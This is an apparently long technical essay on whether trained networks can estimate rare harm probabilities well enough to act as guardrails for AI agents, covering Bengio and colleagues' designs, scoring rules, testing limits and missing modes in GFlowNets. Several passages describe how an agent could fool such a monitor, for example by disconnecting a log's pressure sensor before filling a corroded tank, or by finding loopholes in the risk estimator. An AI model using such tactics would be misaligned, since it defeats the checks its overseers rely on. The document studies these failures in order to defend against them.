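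The rule compares acting with abstaining, so the network has to estimate the probability of harm accurately for both. Overestimating it for abstaining can let a dangerous action through, just as underestimating it for acting can. Suppose an action raises the probability of harm from 10^-6 to 10^-3, and the guardrail blocks any action that increases the log-odds of harm by 1 or more. If the network correctly estimates 10^-3 for acting but estimates 5 × 10^-4 for abstaining, the estimated increase in log-odds is only 0.69, and the guardrail allows the action.

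### What a small average loss permits

Training doesn't enforce a limit on the error for each query. It lowers an average, and developers usually report averages too. The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. If harm has true probability p and the network reports q, its expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). A forecaster who reports p itself has an expected loss of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the lowest possible. Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess log loss, which is also called the binary relative entropy:

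p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With P_n in place of p, the same formula measures the approximation error.

Suppose a network outputs 10^-6 for every action and has an average excess log loss of 0.001 nats. If the excess loss is the same for every query, the true probability of harm p satisfies p ln(p/10^-6) − p ≈ 0.001, since the second term of the excess-loss formula is close to −p when p is small. This gives p ≈ 2.3 × 10^-4, so the true risk is about 230 times the network's estimate.

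The excess loss may instead be concentrated in a few queries. If 0.1% of queries account for all of it, each has an excess loss of 1 nat, and p is about 0.095. The first term is then 0.095 × ln(95,000) ≈ 1.09, and the second is about −0.09.

| Share of queries with all the excess loss | Excess loss on each | True harm probability there | Expected harms per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.00023 | 230 |
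| 0.1% | 1 | 0.095 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.76 | 77 |
| 0.007% | 13.8 | 1 | 73 |

The network's own estimates imply one harm per million actions in every row. As the loss becomes concentrated on fewer actions, the total number of harms falls, but the worst actions become far more dangerous. In the last row, the network estimates a one-in-a-million chance of harm for about 70 actions that are certain to cause it. The last row is the worst case, because an estimate of 10^-6 can add at most ln(10^6), or 13.8 nats, to the loss per action.

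The average excess loss would have to stay below about 6 × 10^-6 nats to rule out even one action in a million having a 50% chance of harm but an estimated chance of 10^-6. This is about 160 times smaller than 0.001 nats.

Log loss is at least better suited to estimating the probability of rare harms than squared error. Reporting 10^-6 when the true probability is 10^-3 raises the expected log loss by 0.0059 nats, while the opposite mistake raises it by 0.001, so training penalizes understating a rare harm more than overstating it. Either mistake raises the expected squared error by only about 10^-6, so training on squared error would do little to correct them.

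The average also depends on which questions go into it. The 2026 paper requires the training objective to give some minimum weight to the harm questions that the guardrail uses. If that weight is 1% and the objective is the excess log loss, an overall average of 0.001 allows an average of 0.1 on the harm questions. If that loss is spread evenly over questions where the network estimates a probability of 10^-6, the true probability could be about 1.2%. To judge a guardrail's accuracy, developers would therefore need the loss on harm questions alone, preferably its distribution as well as its mean.

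Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their convergence assumption, the share of queries on which the network reports less than ρ/2 although P_n is above ρ tends to zero with more training, for any small probability level ρ. This is close to the ratio accuracy that a guardrail needs, but it concerns only the share of queries and doesn't specify how much training is needed. They note that after any finite amount of training, the network may still be overconfident on some rare queries, just as an established scientific theory can fail when a new experiment probes untested conditions. For a system that takes a million actions a day, a share of one in a million still means one such query a day.

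### What testing can show

Perhaps developers could estimate the risk without any theory, by running the guardrail on many actions and counting the accidents. If each trial has an independent probability p of harm, the probability that N trials all pass harmlessly is (1 − p)^N. If no harm occurs, setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the rule of three, which also gave the self-driving car its bound of three failures per million miles.

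Testing at this scale does catch large errors. If the true rate were 230 harms per million actions, 13,000 trials would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Even the network in the last row of the table would probably produce a harm within about 41,000 trials. A developer who can run a few million realistic trials can therefore rule out every case in that table.

Showing that p is below 10^-6 takes three million trials without harm, and showing that it is below the target of 2.7 × 10^-11 takes about 110 billion, or 300 years at a million actions a day. Unless testing runs faster than deployment, the time needed is the same however many actions the system takes per day, because showing by this method that the risk is at most 1% per year requires 300 years of operation without harm.

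Flight software engineers faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of one failure in 10^9 ten-hour missions. If the software handles ten inputs a second, the probability of failure on each input can be at most 2.8 × 10^-15. The expected time to the first failure is about 10^10 hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years. Testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

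Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought that cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies. AI developers can copy a network cheaply, and by the same arithmetic a million copies would finish the testing in just over a year. But the copies would all have to face situations as varied as the real ones, and someone would have to determine whether each action caused harm. Butler and Finelli noted that in accelerated testing generally, checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Checking could take far longer for an action whose harm might appear months later or in another company's systems. Developers also can't test potentially catastrophic actions in the real world, and a simulation tests the network only against the simulator's model of what is harmful.

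Another approach is to fix each failure as it appears and extrapolate the trend in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. They generously assumed that the trend would continue until each program reached the required reliability, and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be fixed. For five of the six, it would take between 150,000 and 680,000 years.

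Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. After 40 failures in the testing of one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the achieved mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The analogy to neural networks is loose, because a network is not a program with separate bugs. But common mistakes also dominate a network's average loss, so a steadily falling loss curve can be very weak evidence about the rare ones.

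Littlewood and Strigini also did a Bayesian calculation. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. To give even odds that it will survive 10^9 hours, they would first need to see 10^9 failure-free hours. In one of the paper's examples, an observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe the median is a million hours before the test begins.

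A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer initially knew nothing about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten accurate harm estimators in a row would leave about an 8% chance that the eleventh is inaccurate.

A very small harm probability can still be justified. If every plausible theory of a steel tank implies that it cannot rupture at a tenth of its rated pressure, P_n can be tiny even though nobody has filled a billion tanks, because the theories are supported by other evidence. But the trials cannot confirm that the network reproduces such a small probability accurately, so confidence in that has to come from knowledge of how training works.

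According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The 2026 paper makes a similar concession about AI. Its safety argument depends on dangerous networks being rare among networks with the same training loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest using adversarial testing to search for counterexamples. They say that finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not be enough to certify it.

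## Does training on recorded outcomes lead a network to the true probabilities?

Testing can't confirm very small probabilities, so confidence in an estimator depends partly on how training works. The simplest kind of training uses past cases, each recording a context, an action and whether harm followed. The network outputs a probability of harm for each case, a formula scores the output against the record, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the average score. Although the records contain only "harm" or "no harm", with a suitable formula the output with the best expected score is the true probability.

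### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose harm has probability p in some context and the network outputs q. The expected log loss is again

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression as q changes is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p.

If a network estimates the probability of harm as q and the true probability is p, its squared error is (1 − q)² when harm occurs and q² when it doesn't. The expected error, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The network can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p.

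Statisticians call formulas with this property proper scoring rules. Absolute error isn't proper. Its penalty is 1 − q when harm occurs and q when it doesn't, so the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A network trained on absolute error would learn to output a probability of zero for a corroded tank with a 30% chance of rupturing.

In these formulas, p is the probability given the network's input. If the input doesn't include whether a tank is corroded, and one tank in five is, the best output is 6.8% for every tank.

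The average training loss does not depend on the network's outputs for contexts that never appear in training. An agent may well propose actions of a kind nobody has recorded, and the scoring rule does not guarantee accurate probabilities for those.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design requires a similar property, with the posterior P_n as the target. The training objective must be zero when the network matches P_n on every query and positive otherwise. Whether anyone can build such an objective without first computing P_n is a separate problem.

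### Three sources of error

A proper scoring rule determines which output is best, but a real network can fail to produce that output for three reasons. First, the network may be too small to represent the true probabilities. For example, the risk of a rupture may rise sharply near a certain pressure when the network can only represent gradual changes. Textbooks call this approximation error, but that term can also mean the whole gap between the network and P_n, so "capacity error" is clearer.

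Estimation error comes from having too few records. If the true probability that a corroded tank ruptures is 30%, but five of the ten tanks on record happened to rupture, the output that scores best on those records is 50%. Optimization error arises because the training algorithm improves the parameters in small steps and may stop or get stuck before it reaches the best ones.

More compute can reduce capacity error and optimization error, but only more or better records reduce estimation error. Bengio's proposal therefore aims for P_n, which a network can approach without new data, rather than P*.

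Universal approximation theorems address capacity error. George Cybenko and others proved the first ones in 1989. They show that a large enough network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to within any tolerance above zero, everywhere in the region. So if the harm probability is a continuous function of the input, a large enough network can represent it as closely as required.

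The theorems don't give the network size needed for a particular problem or a method for finding the parameters, which can be computationally hard even when a good network exists. The error tolerance is also absolute, so an estimate within it can still be wrong by a large factor when the harm is rare. Applying the theorems to the log-odds of harm would fix this if the log-odds are continuous and the true probability is bounded away from 0 and 1.

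### How much data the estimate needs

Suppose all we know about the harm probability is that it varies smoothly with the input. Statisticians describe smoothness with a number β, which is roughly how many derivatives the function has. With β = 1, the function can't change faster than some fixed rate. If the input consists of d numbers and there are n records, the typical error of the best possible method on the hardest function of this kind shrinks in proportion to

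n^(−β/(2β+d))

This is the minimax rate, and it limits every method, including neural networks. Halving the error takes 2^(2 + d/β) times as much data.

| Numbers in the input (d) | Smoothness (β) | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 1 | 4,096 times as much |
| 10 | 5 | 16 times as much |
| 100 | 1 | 5 × 10^30 times as much |

The data requirement grows so quickly because records become sparse when there are many inputs. Dividing each of ten sensor readings into ten ranges gives ten billion combinations, and most would have no records nearby. At d = 10 and β = 1, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take a trillion times as much data.

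*Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* (2023) studies networks trained with log loss on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether harm occurs. It finds that if the conditional probability is assumed only to be smooth, these networks are subject to the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that the data they need can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But language models learn useful predictions of the next word or word fragment from contexts of thousands of words, so the functions they learn must have much more structure than smoothness.

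One helpful structure is composition, in which a complicated function is made up of simple steps that each take few inputs. For example, two of the ten sensor readings might determine the thickness of the tank wall, another two might determine the load on it, and thickness and load together might determine the stress. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the rate then depends on the largest number of inputs to any one step. If no step has more than two, halving the error at β = 1 takes about 16 times as much data instead of 4,096 times as much. Networks can exploit this structure even if nobody specifies the steps. A similar gain is possible when the inputs vary in only a few ways, for instance if temperature and pressure determine all ten readings.

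*Nonparametric logistic regression with deep learning* (2024) proves a comparable result for class probabilities. It measures error by Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and so gives rare events more weight than squared error does. If a network reports 10^-6 when the true risk is 10^-3, the squared Hellinger distance is several hundred times larger than the squared error. *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024) shows that, for some processes in which each observation depends on the previous one, a Bayesian-style network predictor trained on log loss comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible convergence rate.

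These results are encouraging but limited. The 2024 result on class probabilities applies to the network with the highest likelihood on the training data, and it doesn't show that ordinary training finds that network. The rates describe average error, so errors in a rare kind of context barely affect them. The compositional structure is also an assumption about the world, plausible for a steel tank but much harder to check for harms that come about through people, markets or other software.

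The records also have to include some cases of harm. If the risk of harm in a group of similar contexts is one in a million, a million records from the group may well contain no harm, and then the best-scoring output for those contexts is zero. The network can give a more accurate estimate only by using what it has learned from other contexts, which again requires the right structure.

### What loss curves leave unknown

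Theory doesn't tell developers how far a particular network is from the truth, so they might hope to read it off their loss curves. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many networks of different sizes. The best known, the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the loss of a predictor that reports the true probabilities. The distance to the truth is therefore L − E, and nobody can observe E directly.

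Estimates of E depend heavily on the formula fitted to the losses. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 networks with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of computer code. The Chinchilla law fitted the losses with an average error of 1.03% and gave an E of about 0.22. The Farseer law, whose exponents change with the size of the network, fitted slightly better (0.82%) but gave an E of zero.

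The best of three networks trained later with a larger compute budget had a loss of 0.2538. This was about 0.03 above E, the loss that the true probabilities would give, according to the Chinchilla law, and about 0.25 above it according to the Farseer law. Farseer had predicted the network's loss far better, at 0.2535 compared with Chinchilla's 0.2623. But an E of zero would mean that the preceding code completely determines each next token, which is hard to believe of code that people write. A formula can therefore predict the next network's loss very well and still be wrong about the limit that the loss approaches as training scales up.

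Even a loss curve that flattens out doesn't show that the network has learned the true probabilities. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of networks trained on images and text, notes that treating the fitted floor as the true uncertainty assumes that errors due to the network's design vanish with scale. If they don't, the curve levels off above the true uncertainty. The floor also depends on how much context the network gets. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), the estimated uncertainty about the next piece of text often kept falling as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters. A model's loss on real text is only an upper limit on the true uncertainty.

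Harm prediction has the same problem. Suppose harm occurs in 0.3% of cases and a network reports 0.3% for all of them. Its log loss is about 0.02 nats. If every case carries a 0.3% risk, the network's estimates are exactly right. If instead the context makes harm certain in 0.3% of cases and impossible in the rest, the network has learned nothing that would help a guardrail. Its loss and calibration are the same in both situations. If more compute lowers the loss, there was something left to learn, but if it doesn't, either explanation could still be right.

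Comparing several networks gives a lower bound on their average error without an estimate of E. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studies ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. The paper defines the spread as the amount by which the members' average loss exceeds the ensemble's loss. No predictor can have an expected loss below E, so the members' average loss must exceed E by at least the spread. The spread doesn't include the rest of the error, which the members share. Sharing the first half of training among the members saves compute but makes the spread about 63% smaller, so it captures even less of the error.

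A guardrail needs an upper limit on the error, and calculating one requires E, the lowest achievable loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the models on recent web text and could only narrow E to between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. A model with a loss of 0.35 could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.09 nats per byte from the truth. They call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. They still find that ensembles reveal a growing share of the error as networks get larger, although the size of that share depends on E.

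### Recorded harm and actual harm

Even a network with no excess loss would output the probability that a harm is recorded, which can differ from the probability that it occurs. If a corroded tank has a 30% chance of rupturing and the plant's log misses one rupture in five at random, the network would output 24%. A safety margin can easily cover an error of that size. The problem is much worse if the log tends to miss the harms that a particular kind of action causes.

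An agent that can tamper with the log is the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues described a version in 2024 in which the log fails only in states that are hard to reach, but an agent can try to reach them. In the plant, the agent might disconnect the log's pressure sensor and then fill the corroded tank. An estimator trained on the log would correctly predict that the log will show no rupture, so the guardrail would allow the action.

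The 2024 paper's guardrail has some protection against this because it keeps several theories. Suppose the log has been correct so far, and the theories "harm is what actually happens to the tank" and "harm is what the log lists" each still have a posterior of 50%. When the agent proposes to disconnect the sensor and fill the tank, the probability of harm is 30% under the first theory and almost zero under the second. The average is about 15% and the cautious rule gives 30%, both above a 5% threshold. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

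The protection can disappear if the log misses a rupture. Suppose the first theory gave the resulting entry a probability of one in a thousand, while the second gave it a probability near one. The first theory's posterior falls to about 0.1%, and the average harm probability for the same action falls to 0.03%. A second missed rupture would reduce the posterior to about one in a million. The proven lower limit on the true theory's posterior doesn't help, because it applies to the theory that generates the data, which is now the one about the log.

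The starting ratio may be unfavourable too. The theory "harm is whatever the log lists" could be much shorter to write down than a definition of harm. If it were 20 bits shorter, a prior that favours short theories would make the theory about actual harm about a million times less probable, and the cautious rule would keep that theory only if α were small enough to block nearly everything.

Training on human labels raises a related problem, which Paul Christiano and colleagues named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. A network trained to predict sensor readings may represent the tank's condition internally, including a rupture that nobody has noticed. Developers would like its answers about harm to draw on that representation. But they can train those answers only on cases that people have labelled, and at least two ways of answering fit the labels. The network could report the tank's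 condition, or it could predict what a person would conclude from the evidence.

The two ways give different answers only when the evidence misleads people. If the training data include no such cases, both have the same loss. If they include some, the labels in those cases are wrong, so predicting the person's conclusion has the lower loss. A proper scoring rule would then favour the answer developers don't want, and training on more labels of the same kind would only increase its advantage.

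### Separating facts from claims

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues addresses this by changing the training data. An automated process marks each record as a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the date and place. In one of their examples, a Flat Earth Society web page would become a record that the society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true although the claim is false, so the network can learn from it without accepting the claim.

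The truth of the claim then becomes a latent variable, a quantity that doesn't appear in the data but helps explain them. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted x, training has to include "x is true" among the possible explanations, and the network gives it a probability. Developers can then ask the network how likely it is that the tank ruptured, instead of how likely it is that the log records a rupture.

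Suppose 10% of fillings cause a rupture, and the supervisor fails to log one rupture in five but never logs one that didn't happen. A log entry of "no rupture" lowers the probability of a rupture from 10% to 2.2%. Then suppose a gauge reading drops suddenly, which happens after 90% of ruptures and 1% of other fillings, regardless of the log entry. The probability rises to 67%, despite the "no rupture" entry.

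This answer depends on knowing that the log misses one rupture in five, but no record gives that figure. The network has to estimate each source's reliability from how well that source agrees with other sources and with measurements. That can work when sources make mistakes independently. If an insurer's report and a newspaper story both copy the log, the three agree perfectly but provide no more evidence than the log alone.

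Bengio and colleagues state two assumptions that the approach needs. One, Assumption 4.10, is that with enough data, the theories with the highest posterior will typically give facts about the world a central role in explaining what people say. They argue that facts usually cause beliefs, and that one fact can explain many statements by different people, while a theory that treats each statement separately needs a new explanation for each. This argument is convincing for something like the toxicity of a common chemical, which many laboratories have measured and many people have written about. It is weaker for an incident that left a single log entry, because there is little for the fact to explain.

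The assumption could also hold without solving the problem. Under it, any property of the world other than a communication act is factual, including people's beliefs. "Informed people believe the tank is sound" might explain the written record at least as well as "the tank is sound". The network might therefore use the words "the tank is sound" to mean that informed people believe it is.

Assumption 4.11 is meant to rule this out. Under it, a network with enough data and compute won't confidently exclude the intended meaning of a statement unless the data logically justify it. This requirement is fairly modest, since the network can remain unsure between several meanings, and a guardrail can respond by being more cautious. Bengio and colleagues argue that a statement's meaning has to fit its paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and related measurements all at once, and that a hidden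 meaning would make the data harder to compress. They also point to the language skills of existing models. But their network would not start from one of those models, so it would have to learn those skills from the newly marked data, and they have not yet shown that it would.

The compression argument works well against an arbitrary hidden meaning but less well against "what informed people believe", which fits paraphrases, translations and logical consequences almost as well as the truth does. Informed belief and the truth differ mainly where people are wrong, so separating them depends mostly on direct measurements, which can also be wrong. If an agent tampers with a gauge and the marking process records "the pressure was 4 bar" as a fact, the false record enters at the most trusted level. Recording only that the gauge displayed 4 bar would avoid this, but the network would then have to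 infer the true pressure. Bengio and colleagues allow for rare marking errors and suggest checks on data quality, but they exclude deliberately manipulated data from their analysis.

They say both assumptions should be tested in any real implementation, and acknowledge that the design only partly solves eliciting latent knowledge, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words. Their proposed tests compare answers about facts with answers about claims, and check that answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A network that reported informed opinion could pass many of these tests. A more demanding test would use staged incidents in which the experimenters know that every human account is wrong and only the physical measurements point to the truth.

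## Can a network learn a posterior that nobody can compute exactly?

Unlike training on recorded outcomes, training towards the posterior P_n does not depend on new records. The prior and the existing data determine P_n for every question, so developers can keep generating training signals from them for as long as they can pay for the computing. Bengio relied on this in February 2024, when he wrote that developers could "arbitrarily improve the approximation" with a larger network and longer training.

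P_n is hard to compute because Bayes' rule divides each theory's prior times its likelihood (the probability of the data under that theory) by the sum of these products over all theories. A computer can calculate the product for a single theory by running that theory on the data. But there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and a machine that checked a billion of them per second would need about 80 trillion years.

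Amortized inference means training one network to output posterior probabilities. The training happens once, and each answer afterwards takes little computation. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called this "a plausible answer" to the problem of tractability. At least two methods can train such a network without calculating the total needed to normalize the posterior.

### Learning from simulated cases

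In the first method, a computer generates the training cases. For each one, it draws a theory at random from the prior, simulates observations under that theory, and then simulates whether the proposed action causes harm. The network takes in the observations and outputs a probability of harm, which the computer scores with log loss.

Suppose we simulate a million tanks, of which about 800,000 are sound and 200,000 are corroded. About 512,000 of the sound tanks and 32,000 of the corroded ones give two steady readings. If all 544,000 are then filled, about 5,120 sound tanks and 9,600 corroded ones rupture, which is 2.7% of those filled. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the output that minimizes expected loss after two steady readings is 2.7%, the same as the posterior predictive probability from Bayes' rule.

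The network can also output probabilities for the theories themselves. The loss is then −ln q(theory | data), where q is the network's probability for the theory that generated the simulated data. On average, this loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the exact posterior. The divergence is zero only when the two are equal, so a network at the minimum gives the exact posterior for every data set that the simulations can produce. Researchers call this neural posterior estimation. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same idea to train "prior-data fitted networks", which approximate the posterior predictive for any prior from which a computer can sample data.

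Simulation also makes up for the shortage of recorded harms. If a harm occurs once in a million cases, a billion simulations contain about a thousand examples. These examples reflect only what the theories predict, but the same is true of P_n.

The method works poorly when the prior is very broad. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, the simulations pick it about once in 10^30 draws. After enough real data, the theory's posterior could be close to 1, but the network would never have trained on a case in which it was true. The real data would also look unlike the training cases, because most short programs produce nothing resembling an incident log or a scientific paper. The method therefore suits narrow problems for which engineers can write a simulator they trust.

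### Checking one theory at a time

The second method trains on the real data. The network proposes theories, each with a probability q, and training compares q with the product from Bayes' rule. In an exact posterior, q(theory) equals prior × likelihood / Z, where Z is the total over all theories. Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives an expression that should be zero, and the loss is its square:

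(log Z + log q(theory) − log prior − log likelihood)²

Nobody knows Z, so it starts as a guess, and training adjusts it along with the network. Suppose the guess for Z is 0.5 for the tank after two steady readings, and the network gives each theory a probability of one half.

| Theory | Prior × likelihood | Z × q at the start | Loss at the start | Z × q after training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
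| Sound | 0.512 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.512 | 0 |
| Corroded | 0.032 | 0.25 | 4.2 | 0.032 | 0 |

When the loss is zero for every theory, Z × q equals each theory's product. The values of q add up to 1, so Z must equal the sum of the products, 0.544. Dividing each product by Z gives the exact posterior probabilities, 94.1% and 5.9%, without anyone having to compute the sum.

This loss is called trajectory balance. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Trajectory balance* for generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build an object in steps. If a network writes a theory one word at a time, q(theory) is the product of the probabilities of its words. When several sequences of steps can lead to the same object, as when a network draws a graph by adding edges in any order, the loss needs an extra term to account for the different routes. Text written one word at a time has only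 one route, so it doesn't need this term.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design requires a training objective that is zero only when the network matches P_n. Trajectory balance nearly provides one, and it doesn't require computing P_n first. Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every possible sequence of steps, the network samples theories in exact proportion to their products. But training only measures the loss on the theories that come up, so the proof applies to the average training loss only if the sampling has full support, meaning every theory has some chance of coming up. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) states that, with full support, the average loss is zero if and only if the loss is zero on every sequence.

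### Missing theories

In his February 2024 post, Bengio divided a network's possible errors into three kinds. Missing modes are theories that have high posterior probability but receive almost none from the network. Spurious modes are wrong theories that the network treats as plausible. Local inaccuracy occurs when the network identifies the right theories but its probabilities for them are slightly off. He expected that the training error would measure local inaccuracy and that further training would fix it. He considered missing modes "the really serious danger".

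Suppose only two theories fit the data, A and B, and each has a prior × likelihood of 0.1. The correct Z is then 0.2, and each theory has a posterior of 50%. The proposed action has no chance of causing harm under A and a 40% chance under B, so the posterior predictive probability of harm is 20%. But the network settled on A early in training. It now gives B a probability of 10^-9, and its estimate of Z has moved to 0.1.

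| Theory | Posterior | Network's q | Loss | How often the network samples it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Nearly always |
| B | 0.5 | 10^-9 | 429 | Once in a billion samples |

If the training samples come from the network itself, the average loss is 429 × 10^-9, or about 4 × 10^-7. The loss looks almost perfect to the developers, but the network outputs a harm probability of 4 × 10^-10 instead of 0.2. Any guardrail would allow the action. The cautious rule from the 2024 bounds wouldn't help either, because it takes the highest harm probability among the theories that are plausible under the network's estimates, and B is not among them.

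The loss looks good because Z has adapted to the error. If Z were fixed at its correct value of 0.2, the loss on A would be (ln 2)², or about 0.48, and the problem would be obvious. But Z is the sum that nobody can calculate. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) proves a general version of this for networks that deliberately exclude some objects. At zero loss, Z equals the total over the remaining objects, and the network samples those in the right proportions.

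The choice of loss function makes some difference. *Beyond Squared Error* (2024) identifies "zero-avoiding" losses, under which a fully trained network gives every object with a positive target some positive probability. But 10^-9 is a positive probability, so this property alone would not correct the network in the example. Training on simulations from the prior would work better. If A and B had equal priors, the simulations would pick B as often as A, and each time they picked B, the network would receive a log loss of about 21 nats for data that both theories explain equally well. This protection disappears when B has a tiny prior and gets its high posterior from the data.

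A wrong theory that predicts harm makes the guardrail too cautious, so Bengio thought spurious modes were less worrying, but a wrong theory that predicts safety can hide a real risk. If the network gives 90% to a false theory that predicts no harm and 5% each to A and B, its average harm probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Bengio proposed looking for a theory whose probability times its harm probability exceeds a threshold, and for B that product also falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Spurious modes are still much easier to correct, because the network samples them often and checking them against the data gives a large loss.

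### Exploration and human theories

Bengio's first remedy for missing modes was to draw some theories from a more exploratory source than the network. If 1% of the training samples came from a source that picks A and B equally often, B would make up one sample in 200, and the average loss would jump from 4 × 10^-7 to about 2.1. Further training would quickly correct the network.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, mixed samples from the network being trained, a "tempered" version of it with flatter probabilities, and a store of past samples. If tempering replaced the probability of each theory with its square root and rescaled, B would go from one in a billion to about one in 32,000, so training would soon find it. But if the network gave B a probability of 10^-30, the tempered version would give it only 10^-15. The store doesn't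 help until another source has found B.

Mixing in completely random theories always satisfies the full-support condition, because it gives every theory some chance of being sampled. But the condition guarantees very little in practice. If B is one particular 100-bit program, random sampling would take about 10^30 attempts to find it. A good exploratory source has to favor promising theories, and for some problems no efficient search may exist.

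The second remedy is to make the network consider theories that people have already written down. A prior that favours short descriptions would give these theories an advantage, because a theory can refer to a scientific paper instead of spelling out its contents. The network would compare each one with the data and drop those that the data contradict. Bengio concluded that the network could then have missing modes, "but only for theories that humans also miss".

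This is a good safeguard against overlooking a known danger, such as corrosion in a steel tank. It is weaker for accidents that involve several known causes. If engineers have documented 1,000 ways parts of a plant can fail, there are about 166 million combinations of three, and training on each failure separately does not guarantee that the network considers the right combination. Human theories are also often too vague to determine a likelihood. A textbook might explain why corroded tanks rupture without giving the probability that a corroded tank shows a steady reading. A person or another network would have to supply such missing probabilities.

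Bengio also argued that the same network would both propose actions and check them, so a theory left out of the checking would also be left out of the proposals. A system that leaves out theory B can't make plans that depend on B. But it could still propose a harmful action for a reason unrelated to B, such as filling a tank because the plant needs storage. The argument also doesn't apply when the guardrail checks a different AI system, whose plans may depend on B. Bengio and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, when they asked how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

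### Tests of approximate posteriors

Scientists who use computer simulations have the most experience with checking such networks. For example, they might infer the masses of two black holes from a gravitational wave, using a program that simulates the wave for any pair of masses. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested neural posterior estimation and several competing methods on seven such problems, including ones about the spread of an infection and the populations of predators and prey.

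Their coverage test draws true values from the prior, simulates an observation from them, and finds the network's 95% credible region, the smallest set of values to which the network gives a total probability of 95%. Over many repetitions, the region should contain the true values 95% of the time. If it contains them only 80% of the time, the network is overconfident, because it rules out too many values that could be right.

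Hermans and colleagues trained networks on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For each number of simulations, they trained five networks with each amortized method and tested them on at least 5,000 new cases. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with fewer simulations, but using many did not guarantee that it went away. Averaging five independently trained networks consistently gave better coverage than the typical single network, although the average could still be overconfident.

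These problems were much simpler than modelling the world. Hermans and colleagues inferred at most three unknown quantities at a time, and expected similar or worse behaviour with more. They also assumed that the simulator was an accurate model of reality, a form of realizability. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which includes an updated version of the study, still describes perfect approximations as unfeasible and argues that avoiding overconfidence as far as possible is a more realistic goal.

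A coverage test would catch the missing mode in the example above if A and B had equal priors. The test draws the true theory from the prior, so B would be true in about half the cases where the data fit both. The network's 95% region would contain only A, so it would include the true theory in only about 50% of those cases. But if B had a prior of one in a million, missing it would lower the overall coverage by at most one in a million, and 5,000 test cases would almost certainly not include it. The experiments tested credible regions of up to 95%, and a theory outside such a region can still have a posterior of several percent, which is far too much to ignore for a guardrail meant to prevent catastrophes.

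Hermans and colleagues note that a network can also pass the test by ignoring the data and always returning the prior. They would count such a network as conservative, and for scientists it usually is, because it rules nothing out. In a guardrail, it can be dangerous. After six steady readings and six drops, the exact posterior gives the tank a 22% chance of rupturing, but this network would report 6.8%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow the tank to be filled. An estimator that errs towards uncertainty about theories can still underestimate the probability of harm.

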